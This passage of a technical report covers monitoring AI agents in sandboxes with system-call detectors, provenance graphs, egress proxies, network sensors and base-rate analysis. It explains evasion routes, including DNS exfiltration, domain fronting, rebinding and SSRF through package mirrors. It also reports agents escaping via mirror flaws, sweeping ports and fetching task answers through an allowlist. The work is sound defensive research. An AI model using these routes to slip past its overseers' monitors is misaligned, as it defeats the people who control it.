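The 1996 version stored ordered pairs of calls and the distance between them instead of whole sequences. With distances of one and two, five of the new trace's 15 pairs are unseen. In both versions, the program could read `.env` instead of its usual settings file without causing a mismatch, as long as it made the same calls in the same order.

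Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on `sendmail`, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. In a sample run, almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. With windows of 11 calls, successful attacks on `sendmail` produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%. A harmless mistake, in which two mail accounts forwarded messages to each other, produced a rate of 2.3%, higher than some of the attacks. A mismatch therefore indicated unusual behavior, but not always an intrusion.

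The 1998 database was also small, describing normal `sendmail` behavior with 1,318 sequences of ten calls, although the 53 kinds of call in the traces could form more than 10¹⁷ such sequences. Most successful attacks produced at least one sequence that differed from every normal sequence in at least half of its positions. The attack with the weakest signal, which tricked `sendmail` into writing to a file through an old mail alias, differed in only two of the ten positions.

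Warrender and colleagues then compared STIDE with three other methods to see whether more sophisticated models would do better. These were a version of STIDE that also treated rare sequences as suspicious, a program that learned rules for predicting the last call in a sequence, and a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as hidden states with probabilities of moving between them. At suitable thresholds, STIDE and the Markov model both had an average true-positive rate of 96.9%, and the learned rules reached 95.3%. But training the Markov model on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods.

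False alarms depended more on the monitored program than on the method. `sendmail`, the most complicated program, was among the worst. Traces of the printing program `lpr` came from two universities, and the set covering fifteen months produced more false alarms than the set covering two weeks. Warrender and colleagues suspected that users and network settings had changed more over the longer period, which would mean that even a simple program's profile goes out of date.

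Their false-positive rate is the share of windows, not sessions, that are wrongly flagged, so even a rate that looks tiny can be too high. They wanted it well below one in 1,000 because a trace often had about a thousand calls. At one in 1,000, the average agent session recorded by King and colleagues, with 3,500 events, would contain three or four wrongly flagged windows.

*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) extended the method from raising alerts to automatically delaying system calls. Critics of the method pointed to the number of false alarms. A careful attacker can also imitate a program's normal sequences to avoid detection.

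### Provenance graphs

A sequence model with a window of six calls can't connect a file read with a message sent thousands of calls later. A provenance graph can, because it records which process read, wrote or started what, however much time passes in between. In the earlier example of `python build.py`, the graph would contain this path:

```
.env  --read by-->  python (process 41)  --sent to-->  198.51.100.7
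```

An analyst investigating a suspicious connection can follow the arrows backwards to find where the data might have come from. Like the system-call log, the path doesn't prove that the file's contents were sent. If the process had read 500 files before connecting, all 500 would be possible sources. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this problem "dependency explosion" and associates it with long-running processes that have many connections. An agent's harness is probably such a process because it handles every tool call, so a path through it can link almost any two events in a session.

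Many recent detectors look for anomalies in the graph. They train a model, often a graph neural network, on logs from a period believed to be free of attacks. The model then flags parts of a new graph that don't fit the patterns in those logs. The training period has to include the normal flows of data. If it also includes an intrusion, the model will treat that intrusion as normal too.

UNICORN, which Han, Pasquier and colleagues published in 2020, uses provenance to detect advanced persistent threats, which are intrusions that can unfold over a long time. Chen and colleagues adapted it to agents by building one graph per run. They trained a separate model for each of four kinds of work, such as coding or system operations, and set the alarm threshold at three standard deviations. UNICORN classified each run as a whole, on the assumption that harmless runs of the same kind of work produce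 similar graphs.

Designers have to choose how much of a graph each alert covers. An alert about a large section is more likely to be right, but somebody has to look through the section, which may contain thousands of processes and files. An alert about a single process or file is easier to check but more often wrong, because so few of them are malicious. Sun and colleagues cite a recording from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which fewer than 50 of more than 800,000 items were malicious. If there were 50, a detector that found them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 8,000 false alerts, and roughly one alert in 160 would be correct.

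The published tools performed about as badly as that calculation suggests. Sun and colleagues measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct, on data from the same DARPA programme. Two detectors based on graph neural networks, Flash and MAGIC, scored 0.6% and 0.4%, while a later one, ORTHRUS, scored 32%. Sun and colleagues were promoting a competing system, so their figures aren't neutral, but the gap between ORTHRUS and the other two suggests that design matters a great deal even among graph methods.

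### Classifiers and language models

A simpler kind of learned detector works from a few measurements of each event. Chen and colleagues built one for changes to an agent's own notes and settings. From harmless runs, they computed the average and standard deviation of two quantities for each file and type of change: the change in size, $\delta$, and the logarithm of the time since the previous change, $q$. The score of a new event is

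$$\text{score} = \max\left(\frac{|\delta-\mu_\delta|}{\sigma_\delta},\ \frac{|q-\mu_q|}{\sigma_q}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, with a minimum value for $\sigma_\delta$ so that tiny variations don't set off the alarm. A score of 2 or more raises an alert. If a notes file usually grows by 200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 50, an addition of 320 bytes scores (320 − 200)/50 = 2.4 and is flagged. An addition of 210 bytes at a typical time passes, whatever it says.

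This detector needs only harmless examples. Chen and colleagues also trained three supervised classifiers, which need examples of attacks as well. One was a decision tree, which sorts events using a series of yes-or-no questions about quantities such as size and timing. Supervised training can find combinations of measurements that separate attacks from ordinary work, but how well these classifiers work depends on how closely future attacks resemble the 23 used as examples.

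Language models add knowledge from outside the logs a detector is trained on. The text they learned from describes attack techniques and tools, so they can recognise a known tool without a hand-written rule and explain an alert in plain language. The explanation is useful because many detectors report little more than a name. In one of the DARPA attacks, the attacker tried to insert a malicious module into `sshd`, the program that handles remote logins. A graph detector would report only `sshd`, which also handles every legitimate remote login.

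Sun and colleagues first tried giving logs directly to language models. All the models they tested spotted a password-guessing tool called `WinBrute.exe`, but they missed an attack tool that the intruder had renamed `/tmp/vUgefal`. The models also tended to label unusual but harmless activity as malicious. Some logs were also too long to process at once. One DARPA log was almost 33 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), while GPT-4o accepted 128,000.

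To get around these problems, Sun and colleagues built a system called SHIELD:

1. It cleans the log and divides it into time windows.
2. A smaller neural network picks out the windows likely to contain an attack.
3. SHIELD selects the most suspicious events in those windows and adds related events from nearby in the graph of processes and files.
4. It gives the language model this evidence together with a profile of the machine's normal activity.
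5. The model identifies the malicious events and writes an account of the attack.

SHIELD's average precision was 98% on the DARPA data, 96% on a second collection of logs and 69% on a third. DeepSeek-R1 performed best among the four language models, with OpenAI's o3-mini close behind. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the failures of direct prompting may be a poor guide to what a current model would miss. Agent sessions are also far shorter than the DARPA logs. A session of 3,500 events, at roughly 40 tokens each, is about 140,000 tokens, so much less filtering may be necessary.

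A language model that reads logs might follow instructions hidden in them, because an attacker can choose the file names and command lines that logs contain. Rules and sequence databases don't have this weakness. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can't compromise any part of SHIELD, including the language model, but an operator can't rely on that assumption in a sandbox where the attack itself may be a prompt injection.

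### Why servers fit these methods better than agents do

Forrest and colleagues had good reason to expect repetition from a server program, since its code stays the same and the system calls sit at fixed places in that code. Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored such programs rather than people because people do a wider range of things and change their habits over time. A single-purpose container is at least as predictable as an old mail server. It runs one application, and operators usually replace it instead of installing new software in it.

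A general-purpose agent breaks the assumption that future harmless activity will resemble past harmless activity. It can combine programs in new ways, install versions that the profile doesn't cover, and write scripts that nobody has run before. Many of the programs it runs still behave consistently. For example, `cat` makes much the same calls whether a person or an agent starts it. But a profile of Python helps little, because the interpreter makes whatever calls the script requires. When Chen and colleagues trained STIDE on harmless agent runs, it flagged 58 of 60 new harmless runs.

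The sequence method also assumes that an attack will make a program behave abnormally. This is reasonable when an intruder exploits a bug in a mail server. Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password, because no program would malfunction. A prompt-injected agent can similarly misuse access that the operator gave it, using programs that all work as intended.

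An operator can make an agent's behavior more predictable by giving it a narrow job. An agent that updates the same report every night, with a fixed set of tools, should be much easier to profile than one that accepts any programming task.

Running several detectors at once catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Hofmeyr and colleagues considered $L$ independent layers of detection, each missing an attack with probability $p_n$ and raising a false alarm with probability $p_p$. The chance that an attack passes every layer is $p_n^L$, but the expected number of false alarms is $L\,p_p$. If each detector misses 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions, two together miss only 4% of attacks, but they raise an average of 100 false alarms per 1,000 harmless sessions instead of 50. For this reason, Hofmeyr and colleagues were more willing to accept missed attacks than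 false alarms in any one layer. The 4% figure also assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, which is doubtful when they read the same system calls, because an attack whose calls look ordinary may get past all of them.

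## How network monitoring of a sandbox works

Network records are partly independent of system calls, and an operator can collect them where an agent with root in its sandbox can't alter them. But they don't show which files a program read, and how much they show about a connection depends on where the operator records it.

### From the sandbox outward

A connection from a sandbox to a website can pass five places where an operator can record it:

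1. The sandbox's virtual network interface. A sensor on the host's side of it can copy every packet, including traffic to other sandboxes on the same machine, which may never reach a firewall.
2. The DNS resolver, which translates a name such as `pypi.org` into an IP address.
3. The egress proxy or package mirror. An egress proxy makes outside connections on the sandbox's behalf. A package mirror fetches software from public registries and keeps copies.
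4. The cluster firewall, which filters traffic between a group of machines and everything else.
5. The cloud provider's flow logs, which summarise traffic at each virtual machine's network interface.

Zeek, an open-source program that turns packets into logs, is a common choice for the first point. The *ssl.log* page of its manual describes a real request from September 2020, in which `curl` fetched the front page of `www.taosecurity.com`. The lines below condense that example. The flow, TLS and request lines use the manual's data, and the other three are reconstructions consistent with that data.

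```
flow      192.168.4.142:58802 -> 13.32.202.2:443  tcp  0.131 s  831 bytes out, 34650 in
TLS       TLSv13  TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256  server_name=www.taosecurity.com
DNS       192.168.4.142  query=www.taosecurity.com  answer=13.32.202.2
request   GET /  host=www.taosecurity.com  user-agent=curl/7.72.0  status=200  28708 bytes
firewall  192.168.4.142 -> 13.32.202.2:443  www.taosecurity.com  allowed
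provider  192.168.4.142 13.32.202.2 58802 443 6 17 1523 1598983678 1598983678 ACCEPT
```

- The flow record, from the virtual interface, gives the two addresses and ports, the duration and the amount of data in each direction. As Zeek's *conn.log* explains, Zeek also gives every connection an identifier and repeats it in its other logs, so an analyst can match this line with the next.
- The TLS record comes from the handshake, the opening messages in which `curl` and the server agree on encryption. `curl` sends the server name unencrypted because one address can host many sites.
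- The DNS record contains the name that the sandbox looked up. According to Elastic's *Zeek fields*, Zeek's version also has a transaction number and the time between query and response. A lookup doesn't prove that a connection followed.
- The request record contains the method (`GET`), the path (`/`) and the headers. Here `curl` printed them itself. A proxy can log them only if it decrypts the connection.
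- The firewall record adds a decision to the addresses, and the server name if the firewall reads handshakes.
- The provider's record covers only the outgoing half. Protocol 6 is TCP, and 17 packets carried 1,523 bytes, including packet headers. A second record would cover the reply.

This request went straight to the site. If `curl` had been set to use a proxy, the flow record would contain the proxy's address instead, and the proxy would normally have looked up the name.

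Provider logs are also slow, which makes them better suited to investigating an attack than to stopping one. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a record covers up to 10 minutes of traffic by default and typically takes another 5 to 10 minutes to arrive, according to AWS's *Flow log records*. Operators can shorten the period each record covers to one minute, and newer machines do so automatically. Even then, a three-minute agent session could end before its first record arrives. The service also skips some records when it exceeds its internal capacity.

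### What encryption hides

Under TLS 1.2, an older version of the encryption protocol, a passive sensor could also read the server's certificate, including its owner and issuer. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate but normally leaves the server name readable. An extension called Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the name as well. It became a published standard in March 2026, as RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced. In a test described in Zeek's manual, a browser used an early form of ECH and also encrypted its DNS queries. None of the logs contained the site's name, so the analyst had only an IP address and traffic sizes and times.

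The operator of a sandbox can avoid most of this loss. According to the IETF standard, ECH is ineffective for privacy without encrypted DNS, and managed networks can disable it or decrypt connections. Clients usually receive ECH keys through DNS, so an operator who runs the resolver can withhold them, but only if the firewall stops the agent from using another resolver.

Decryption takes more effort because the proxy must end the sandbox's encrypted connection, read the request, and open a new encrypted connection to the server. It presents the sandbox with a certificate it made itself, which the sandbox accepts only if the operator has configured it to trust the proxy. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) tried this on simulated MCP traffic. Decryption let sensors read the tool requests, including terminal commands, database queries and file paths, whereas without it they recorded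 handshakes, addresses and sizes. Logs of decrypted requests are detailed enough to be valuable to attackers.

### Egress proxies and allowlists

*AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for controlling coding agents, argues for judging requests instead of connections. At the system-call level, installing a package and sending data to an attacker both appear as a connection to an address on port 443. The system therefore allows connections only within the sandbox's own environment or to a proxy, which judges each request by its method, web address and body.

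An agent could ignore the proxy unless something forces traffic through it. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under tight security settings, uses a firewall rule to reject all traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. The proxy allows 205 domains and denies the rest. A request for a blocked domain gets a 403 error, while an attempt to bypass the proxy gets a refused connection. This difference helps a monitor because an attempted bypass is usually more suspicious than a request for an unlisted site, but a harmless program that ignores proxy settings would also have its connection refused.

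Rules based on domains are coarse. Docker's filtering proxy, for example, restricts domains without inspecting content. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy with finer rules. It checks each request inside the encrypted connection against an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, and denies any request that no rule allows. An operator could let an agent download from one GitHub repository but not upload to another. As in Codex's cloud tasks, a setup script can have wider access than the agent that runs after it. An audit mode logs what a policy would deny without blocking it, so the operator can count false alarms before enforcing the policy.

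Even these rules can allow something the operator meant to prevent. Some coding tasks in *Avalon-M1* used old versions of public Go projects. The public server for Go packages also offered later versions, which could contain the fix the agent was supposed to write, so an agent could download the answer without violating the allowlist. Blocking the project's own path wasn't enough, because copies under other owners' names carried the same version labels.

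*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for agents, lists four known weaknesses of domain allowlists:

- DNS can carry data. A lookup of `c2VjcmV0.example.net` delivers the first part of the name, here an encoded word, to whoever runs the name server for `example.net`. This can work even if the firewall blocks every connection to that site.
- A permitted name can resolve to a private address, such as a cloud provider's metadata service, which can give out login credentials.
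- In DNS rebinding, a name resolves to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to another when the connection starts. A proxy can prevent this by connecting to the address it checked.
- In domain fronting, the handshake contains a permitted server name, but the encrypted request asks for a different site at the same hosting company.

A monitor needs decrypted traffic to detect domain fronting. AWS's firewall can log connections whose server name doesn't match the server's certificate, but with fronting the two may match, because both belong to the permitted site.

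Firewalls that filter by IP address have a different problem, because the addresses of outside services change. In the examples in Zeek's manual, `www.taosecurity.com` had three different addresses in about three weeks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore requires a firewall that can filter by domain name in its design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The design blocks all traffic by default and permits only DNS, a gateway for the agents' tool calls, and a short list of outside hosts, usually just the model's server.

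### Matching traffic against signatures

The simplest detector reports every request that the proxy or firewall refuses. It can't flag an attack that uses a permitted destination, so operators add other methods.

Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector, puts packets back together into complete messages and compares them with rules, many of which describe known malware. An operator could write this one, split here over several lines:

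```
alert http $HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any (
  msg:"password file in upload";
  http.method; content:"POST";
  http.request_body; content:"root:x:0:0:";
  sid:1000001;)
```

- `alert http` tells Suricata to raise an alert on web traffic that meets the conditions.
- `$HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any` limits the rule to traffic from the operator's addresses to outside ones, on any port.
- `msg` is the text of the alert, and `sid` is the rule's number.
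- The two `content` conditions require a `POST` request whose body contains `root:x:0:0:`, the text that normally begins `/etc/passwd`.

The rule would catch an agent that posted that file unencrypted. It would miss the file if the agent compressed or encoded it first, or sent it over HTTPS and no proxy decrypted the traffic. On encrypted traffic, Suricata can inspect only handshakes and flow statistics. Sohail ran 44,236 public rules on simulated agent traffic and got no useful alerts, even with decryption.

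### Scoring regular call-backs

Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals to ask for commands. Black Hills Information Security's *Detecting Malware Beacons With Zeek and RITA* notes that the messages also tend to be the same size, because the controller usually replies that there is no command. RITA, a free tool for finding these call-backs, reads Zeek's flow records and scores each pair of source and destination between 0 and 1, without decrypting anything.

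Two of the measures it applies to the intervals are Bowley skewness, which is near zero when the intervals spread evenly around the middle one, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the middle:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \text{median of } |x_i - Q_2|$$

Here $x_i$ are the intervals, $Q_2$ is their median, and $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. A training exercise from Active Countermeasures, the company behind RITA, includes the start of one suspicious series. Its first 23 intervals have quartiles of 1,063.3, 1,069.75 and 1,075.4 milliseconds, which give a skewness of about −0.07, and their MAD is about 6 milliseconds.

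One of the 23 intervals lasted only 94 milliseconds. It raises the standard deviation to about 200 milliseconds but barely affects the MAD, so a few irregular messages don't hide the pattern. Deliberate random variation in every interval, known as jitter, makes the pattern harder to detect.

Over the whole recording, that pair made 108,858 connections and scored 1. Another pair made only 210 connections, about half of them 300 seconds apart, and scored 0.84. According to Sohail, American government guidelines treat a score of 0.8 as worth acting on. However, a program that checks for updates every five minutes could produce the same pattern.

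RITA version 5 combines four weighted scores, according to the settings documented in pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024). The scores cover the timing of connections, the amount of data, how long the source and destination stay in contact, and how their connections spread over the day. RITA can then raise the total if, for example, few other machines contact the destination.

The tool works better on a machine that runs for days than on a short session. It needs a minimum number of connections per pair, and several of its settings are measured in hours. It also counts connections instead of requests, so a program that sends 100 requests over one connection adds a single record. Sohail's simulated malware scored 0 because its one-minute runs left too few records.

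### Volume, sweeps and encrypted traffic

Volume detectors add up the data that each sandbox sends and raise an alert when the total exceeds a limit. The ratio of outgoing to incoming data is often more informative than the total. `curl` sent 831 bytes and received 34,650 during a download, whereas uploading a stolen database would send far more data than it received. The operator needs a separate limit for traffic to the model's provider, because the harness keeps sending it the growing prompt.

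Any practical limit on outbound data is too high to stop small secrets from leaving. In the `python build.py` example, the script sent 301 bytes, fewer than `curl` needed to fetch one web page. OpenAI has added volume and exfiltration detection to the connections it permits from its research systems, but only as one of several layers.

For DNS, the names looked up matter more than the amount of data. A sandbox that looks up hundreds of long, different names under one domain may be sending data out in those names. The sensor has to record queries to the operator's own resolver, because the sandbox sends its queries there. RITA normally ignores traffic between two internal addresses, but its settings make an exception for DNS queries for this reason.

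A port sweep is an attempt to find services by trying one port on many machines, or many ports on one. It produces many short flows from a single source, most of which fail. A detector can therefore spot a sweep by counting the different addresses and ports that a sandbox tries each minute, without decrypting any traffic. An agent with a short allowlist should rarely contact dozens of internal machines, so a high count is suspicious. OpenAI received a port-sweep alert about agents in its research environment in June 2026. The best place for the sensor is the sandbox's own network interface, because a sensor at the cluster's edge would miss a sweep that stayed inside the cluster.

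Encrypted-traffic analysis is the attempt to infer what a connection is for without decrypting it. Encryption hides the contents of the packets but not their approximate size, direction or timing. In the `curl` example, the page was 28,708 bytes and the sensor recorded 34,650 incoming bytes. The server's handshake messages, mostly its certificates, account for about 5,300 bytes of the difference. An observer who subtracted the size of a typical handshake could estimate the page's size to within a few per cent, and might identify the page from a list of known sizes.

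A classifier does this with many measurements at once, such as packet sizes, the gaps between packets and the length of the connection. Agent traffic may contain extra clues. For example, uploads to the model's provider should jump after the agent reads a large file, because the next prompt includes the file's text. But padding or compression would obscure these sizes, and a classifier trained on one agent may not work on another whose harness sends data differently.

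### Tracing traffic to a session and a process

If each sandbox has its own IP address, an operator can match traffic to a session by recording which sandbox held which address and when. The times matter because later sandboxes may reuse an address.

Traffic records collected beyond a NAT gateway don't distinguish sandboxes, because the gateway replaces the private addresses of many machines with one shared address. AWS's flow logs can record both a packet's original address and that of an intermediate device, but only if operators select the extra fields. For Amazon's own container service, the logs can also include a container's ID. If several containers share a task, that field always contains the first container's ID, regardless of which one sent the traffic.

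All programs in the sandbox share an IP address, so a flow record doesn't show whether a connection came from the agent running `curl` or from a package's install script, without the agent's knowledge. The TLS handshake gives a hint, because programs differ in the encryption options they propose. JA3, an add-on for Zeek, turns these options into a short fingerprint. But programs that use the same networking library can share a fingerprint, and in an example in Zeek's manual, the same copy of `curl` unexpectedly produced two.

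A proxy with access to the sandbox's process table can filter connections by program as well as by destination. In Nvidia's OpenShell, the proxy finds the process behind each connection and looks up which program it is running. Nvidia's *Default Policy Reference* pairs destinations with programs, so a connection goes through only if that program is allowed to contact that host. A rule for `python` would cover every Python script, including one the agent has just written.

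Some traffic never passes through the sandbox's proxy, as with Claude Code's MCP connectors. Anthropic's *Network requirements* describes an application in which Claude's code reaches the network through a local filtering proxy, but the application searches the scientific literature over its own connections.

Package mirrors make it even harder to tell which sandbox made a request. In traffic recorded outside the mirror, every download appears to come from the mirror's address. If the mirror already has a copy of a package, it may make no outside connection at all. The mirror's own log can record which sandbox made each request, ideally with a separate login for each session. At OpenAI, many research sandboxes shared one login for the package mirror, so the account name in a log entry couldn't identify the agent responsible. OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new sandboxes in July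 2026.

### What an allowed service can reach

According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an agent that takes over a permitted service gains access to everything that service can contact. Operators usually judge an allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it, which the paper argues overlooks this risk.

A package mirror is a good example because it has to fetch files from the internet. Suppose a sandbox can contact only the mirror, and the mirror has a flaw called server-side request forgery, which lets a client make it fetch any web address. The agent sends the mirror the address it wants, and the mirror fetches the page and returns it. The sandbox's flow records show only permitted connections to the mirror, and the firewall permits the mirror's outside connection. Agents at OpenAI got out through flaws in a package mirror in July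 2026.

GitLab advises restricting the mirror as well as the sandbox. Sandboxes only need to download files, so the operator can block their access to the mirror's administration pages and the route that renews logins. The mirror needs to contact only the registries it serves, so the operator can block its other outbound connections. An agent that took over the mirror would then still be unable to reach most of the internet.

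The restrictions also make the mirror easier to monitor. Its normal traffic is repetitive, with short connections, small downloads and few failures. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large amounts of outgoing data, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any attempt to use an administration route. Any outside connection from the mirror to something other than a registry should also trigger an alert.

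These signals aren't equally reliable. An agent that guesses package names will produce failed requests during ordinary work, and some legitimate packages are very large. A request to an administration route is much less likely to have an innocent explanation. GitLab offers no test results for any of these signals, but the reasoning is sound, because a mirror's job is far narrower than an agent's. The operator also has to configure the monitor to include this traffic. With its default settings, RITA would ignore connections between a sandbox and an internal mirror because both addresses are inside the network.

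## What each kind of sensor can and cannot tell apart

The table below compares host, network and application evidence for eight things an agent might do. In this comparison, the host sensor records system calls and their arguments, the network sensor sits outside the sandbox and doesn't decrypt traffic, and the application log contains the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The entries describe what a working sensor would record, but a detector might not raise an alert about it.

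| Event | Host | Network | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a credential file | Yes, with the path | No | Only if a tool call or its output shows it |
| Deleting local files | Yes | No | The command, but not always the files |
| Changing the agent's own memory file | The change, but often not the text | No | Usually the new text |
| Gaining root | Usually | No | The agent's commands, but not what a script did |
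| Sweeping ports | Usually | Yes | The command, unless a script does the sweep |
| Sending data to a forbidden address | The attempt, unless a proxy hides the address | The attempt and the refusal | The command, if the agent issued it |
| Sending data to an allowed address | The connection and the files read before it | Destination, size and time | The command, if the agent issued it |
| Giving a misleading answer | No | No | The answer, but not whether it is true |

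Reading or deleting a local file sends no packets, so a network sensor records neither. A file that a tool or script opens by itself may not appear in the application log either, as with the tampered MCP package that King and colleagues describe. What a host sensor records depends on which system calls the operator chose to log. A sensor limited to program starts and connections would record that `rm` had started, but would miss the deletions if a Python script deleted the same files itself.

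Gaining root normally involves a call such as `setuid` or a program such as `sudo`, and a host sensor can record both. An exploit for a kernel bug can instead change a process's privileges inside the kernel, without any call to request them. The log would then contain the calls that triggered the bug, followed by records of a process running as root. The agent might disable the sensor before it recorded much more.

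A port sweep usually produces a burst of `connect` calls. But `nmap` running as root normally builds its own packets instead of calling `connect` for each port, so a host rule that counts those calls would miss the sweep. A network sensor on the sandbox's interface records both kinds of sweep. Attempts to reach forbidden addresses are also easier to identify on the network. If the sandbox uses an egress proxy, the address in each `connect` call is the proxy's, whatever site the program requested.

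An agent's answer might be misleading because a planted document has skewed its recommendation. King and colleagues tested system-call detectors on an attack of this kind. The attack changes only text and has no distinctive pattern of system calls, but the detectors still did somewhat better than chance. The application log contains the false statement but not necessarily the facts needed to check it. Host records can expose false claims about what the agent ran. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed, but the host log contains no test process, the report is probably false.

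How well a network sensor can distinguish misuse from ordinary work depends heavily on whether the harm lies in the connections or in the text they carry. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs, 416 of which were cybersecurity misuse. Attacks on a web application involved scanning and hostile requests, which left clues that were visible without reading the traffic's contents. Writing malicious code produced traffic much like that from writing any other code. The main differences were indirect, such as extra calls to the model when the agent kept trying to get around a security measure.

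### When an attack and ordinary work look the same

Chen and colleagues express the problem as a condition on the detector's input. Let $O$ be what a detector observes, and let $\pi_O(x)$ be the exact input it receives for an operation $x$. An attacker's operation $a$ overlaps with a legitimate operation $\ell$ if

$$\pi_O(a) = \pi_O(\ell).$$

The two operations give the detector identical input. If the detector computes a score $s$ from that input alone, then $s(\pi_O(a)) = s(\pi_O(\ell))$, so it must flag both operations or neither. Better training or a different threshold can't change this. How much this matters depends on how often such pairs occur.

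They are easy to construct for an agent's memory file. Suppose the agent appends one of these lines to `MEMORY.md`:

```
Keep old backups
Wipe old backups
```

Both lines have 16 characters, so the file grows by the same amount either way. The same account also makes the same kind of change to the same file. A detector that receives only those facts can't tell the two lines apart. A file-integrity checker would compute a different hash for each line, but both hashes would differ from the baseline, and neither would show which line is harmful. A detector can therefore fail even when its inputs for the two lines differ.

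A sensor that records the data passed to `write` would capture the words, so the condition would no longer hold. The detector would then have to judge the text, which may not be enough either. If the user had just asked the agent to clear out old backups after every release, the second line would be a reasonable note. Separating the pair reliably requires both the text and the user's request, which is in the application log.

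Chen and colleagues suggest other kinds of context: a trusted program that makes all changes on the agent's behalf, a set phase of the session for updates, separate permissions for different kinds of memory and settings, and knowledge of the current task. They do not establish which combination would be enough. A trusted program helps only if it checks something a compromised agent can't supply, such as the user's approval.

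The researchers compared 21 runs in which an attack changed the agent's memory, instructions or settings with 21 matching harmless runs. In all 42, the host records identified the changed file and the process responsible, but an analyst could not tell from them which changes were malicious. Three Linux access controls, including AppArmor, stopped all six ways of altering `MEMORY.md` that the researchers tried, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved. Ordinary read-only permissions did not fully protect the file, because the agent could still delete or replace it.

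Chen and colleagues contrast these cases with a connection to a forbidden address. If the policy is correct, no legitimate operation makes such a connection, so a rule can block it without disrupting ordinary work. They apply the overlap condition only to an agent's own files, but it also holds for uploads to an allowed site. Suppose an agent pushes 40 kilobytes of code to GitHub, either to the user's repository or to a stranger's. Without decryption, a network detector receives only the destination, size and timing, which can be the same in both cases. A decrypting proxy can tell the two uploads apart by the repository's web address.

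To detect an agent posting a password as a comment in the user's own public repository, the monitor would need the body of the request or a host record that the process had read `.env` beforehand. Even the host record is ambiguous unless the agent's task is known, since a deployment script may have to read `.env` and send settings to a permitted service.

Canale and Soulis (2026) make a similar argument in *Detecting Shadow AI* about finding agents that employees run without permission. An agent holds a connection to an outside service and starts commands, but so does `npm install`. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI, and that no rule based only on processes and connections can distinguish the two. To tell them apart, their detector also identified the service, using Windows's record of recent DNS lookups. For providers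 that shared addresses with other sites, the name was available for only one to five minutes, so a monitor that relies on such context has to collect it promptly.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alerts

Suppose that 10,000 sessions include 10 bad ones, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. It flags 8 of the bad sessions and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 1.6% of the alerts are true. Bayes's theorem gives this share directly. With $I$ for a bad session and $A$ for an alert,

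$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(A \mid \text{not } I)} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.016.$$

For half the alerts to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. That requires a false-positive rate of 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.999, or about 0.08%, which is roughly one false alert per 1,250 harmless sessions.

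| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 10 | about 500 | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 8 | about 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.08% | 8 | about 8 | 50% |

Catching every attack barely raises the share of alerts that are real, whereas reducing false positives raises it a great deal. Trying to catch attacks that look like harmless sessions can therefore lower that share sharply. Suppose a detector catches eight of the ten attacks with no false alerts, but the other two give it the same input as 5% of harmless sessions. Flagging that input would add two true alerts and about 500 false ones. Many operators would sensibly let those two attacks through and look for another source of evidence.

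Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assuming a small office network with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Erbacher writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the problem remains, and that the data-mining detectors popular in Axelsson's day never proved viable because their false-positive rates were too high.

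The required rate also depends on what the detector scores. King and colleagues recorded an average of 3,500 events per session, and at that average the 9,990 harmless sessions would contain about 35 million events. To produce no more than eight false alerts, a detector that raised a separate alert for each suspicious event could wrongly flag only about one event in 4.4 million. A detector that scored whole sessions could meet the same limit with a much higher false-alert rate, but its verdict would come later if it waited for the session to end.

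The target of one true alert in two rests on a judgement about how many false alerts operators will tolerate. Axelsson drew on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He knew of no such experiments in computer security. An operator guarding something very valuable might accept far more false alerts, particularly if an automated check could dismiss most of them with little effort.

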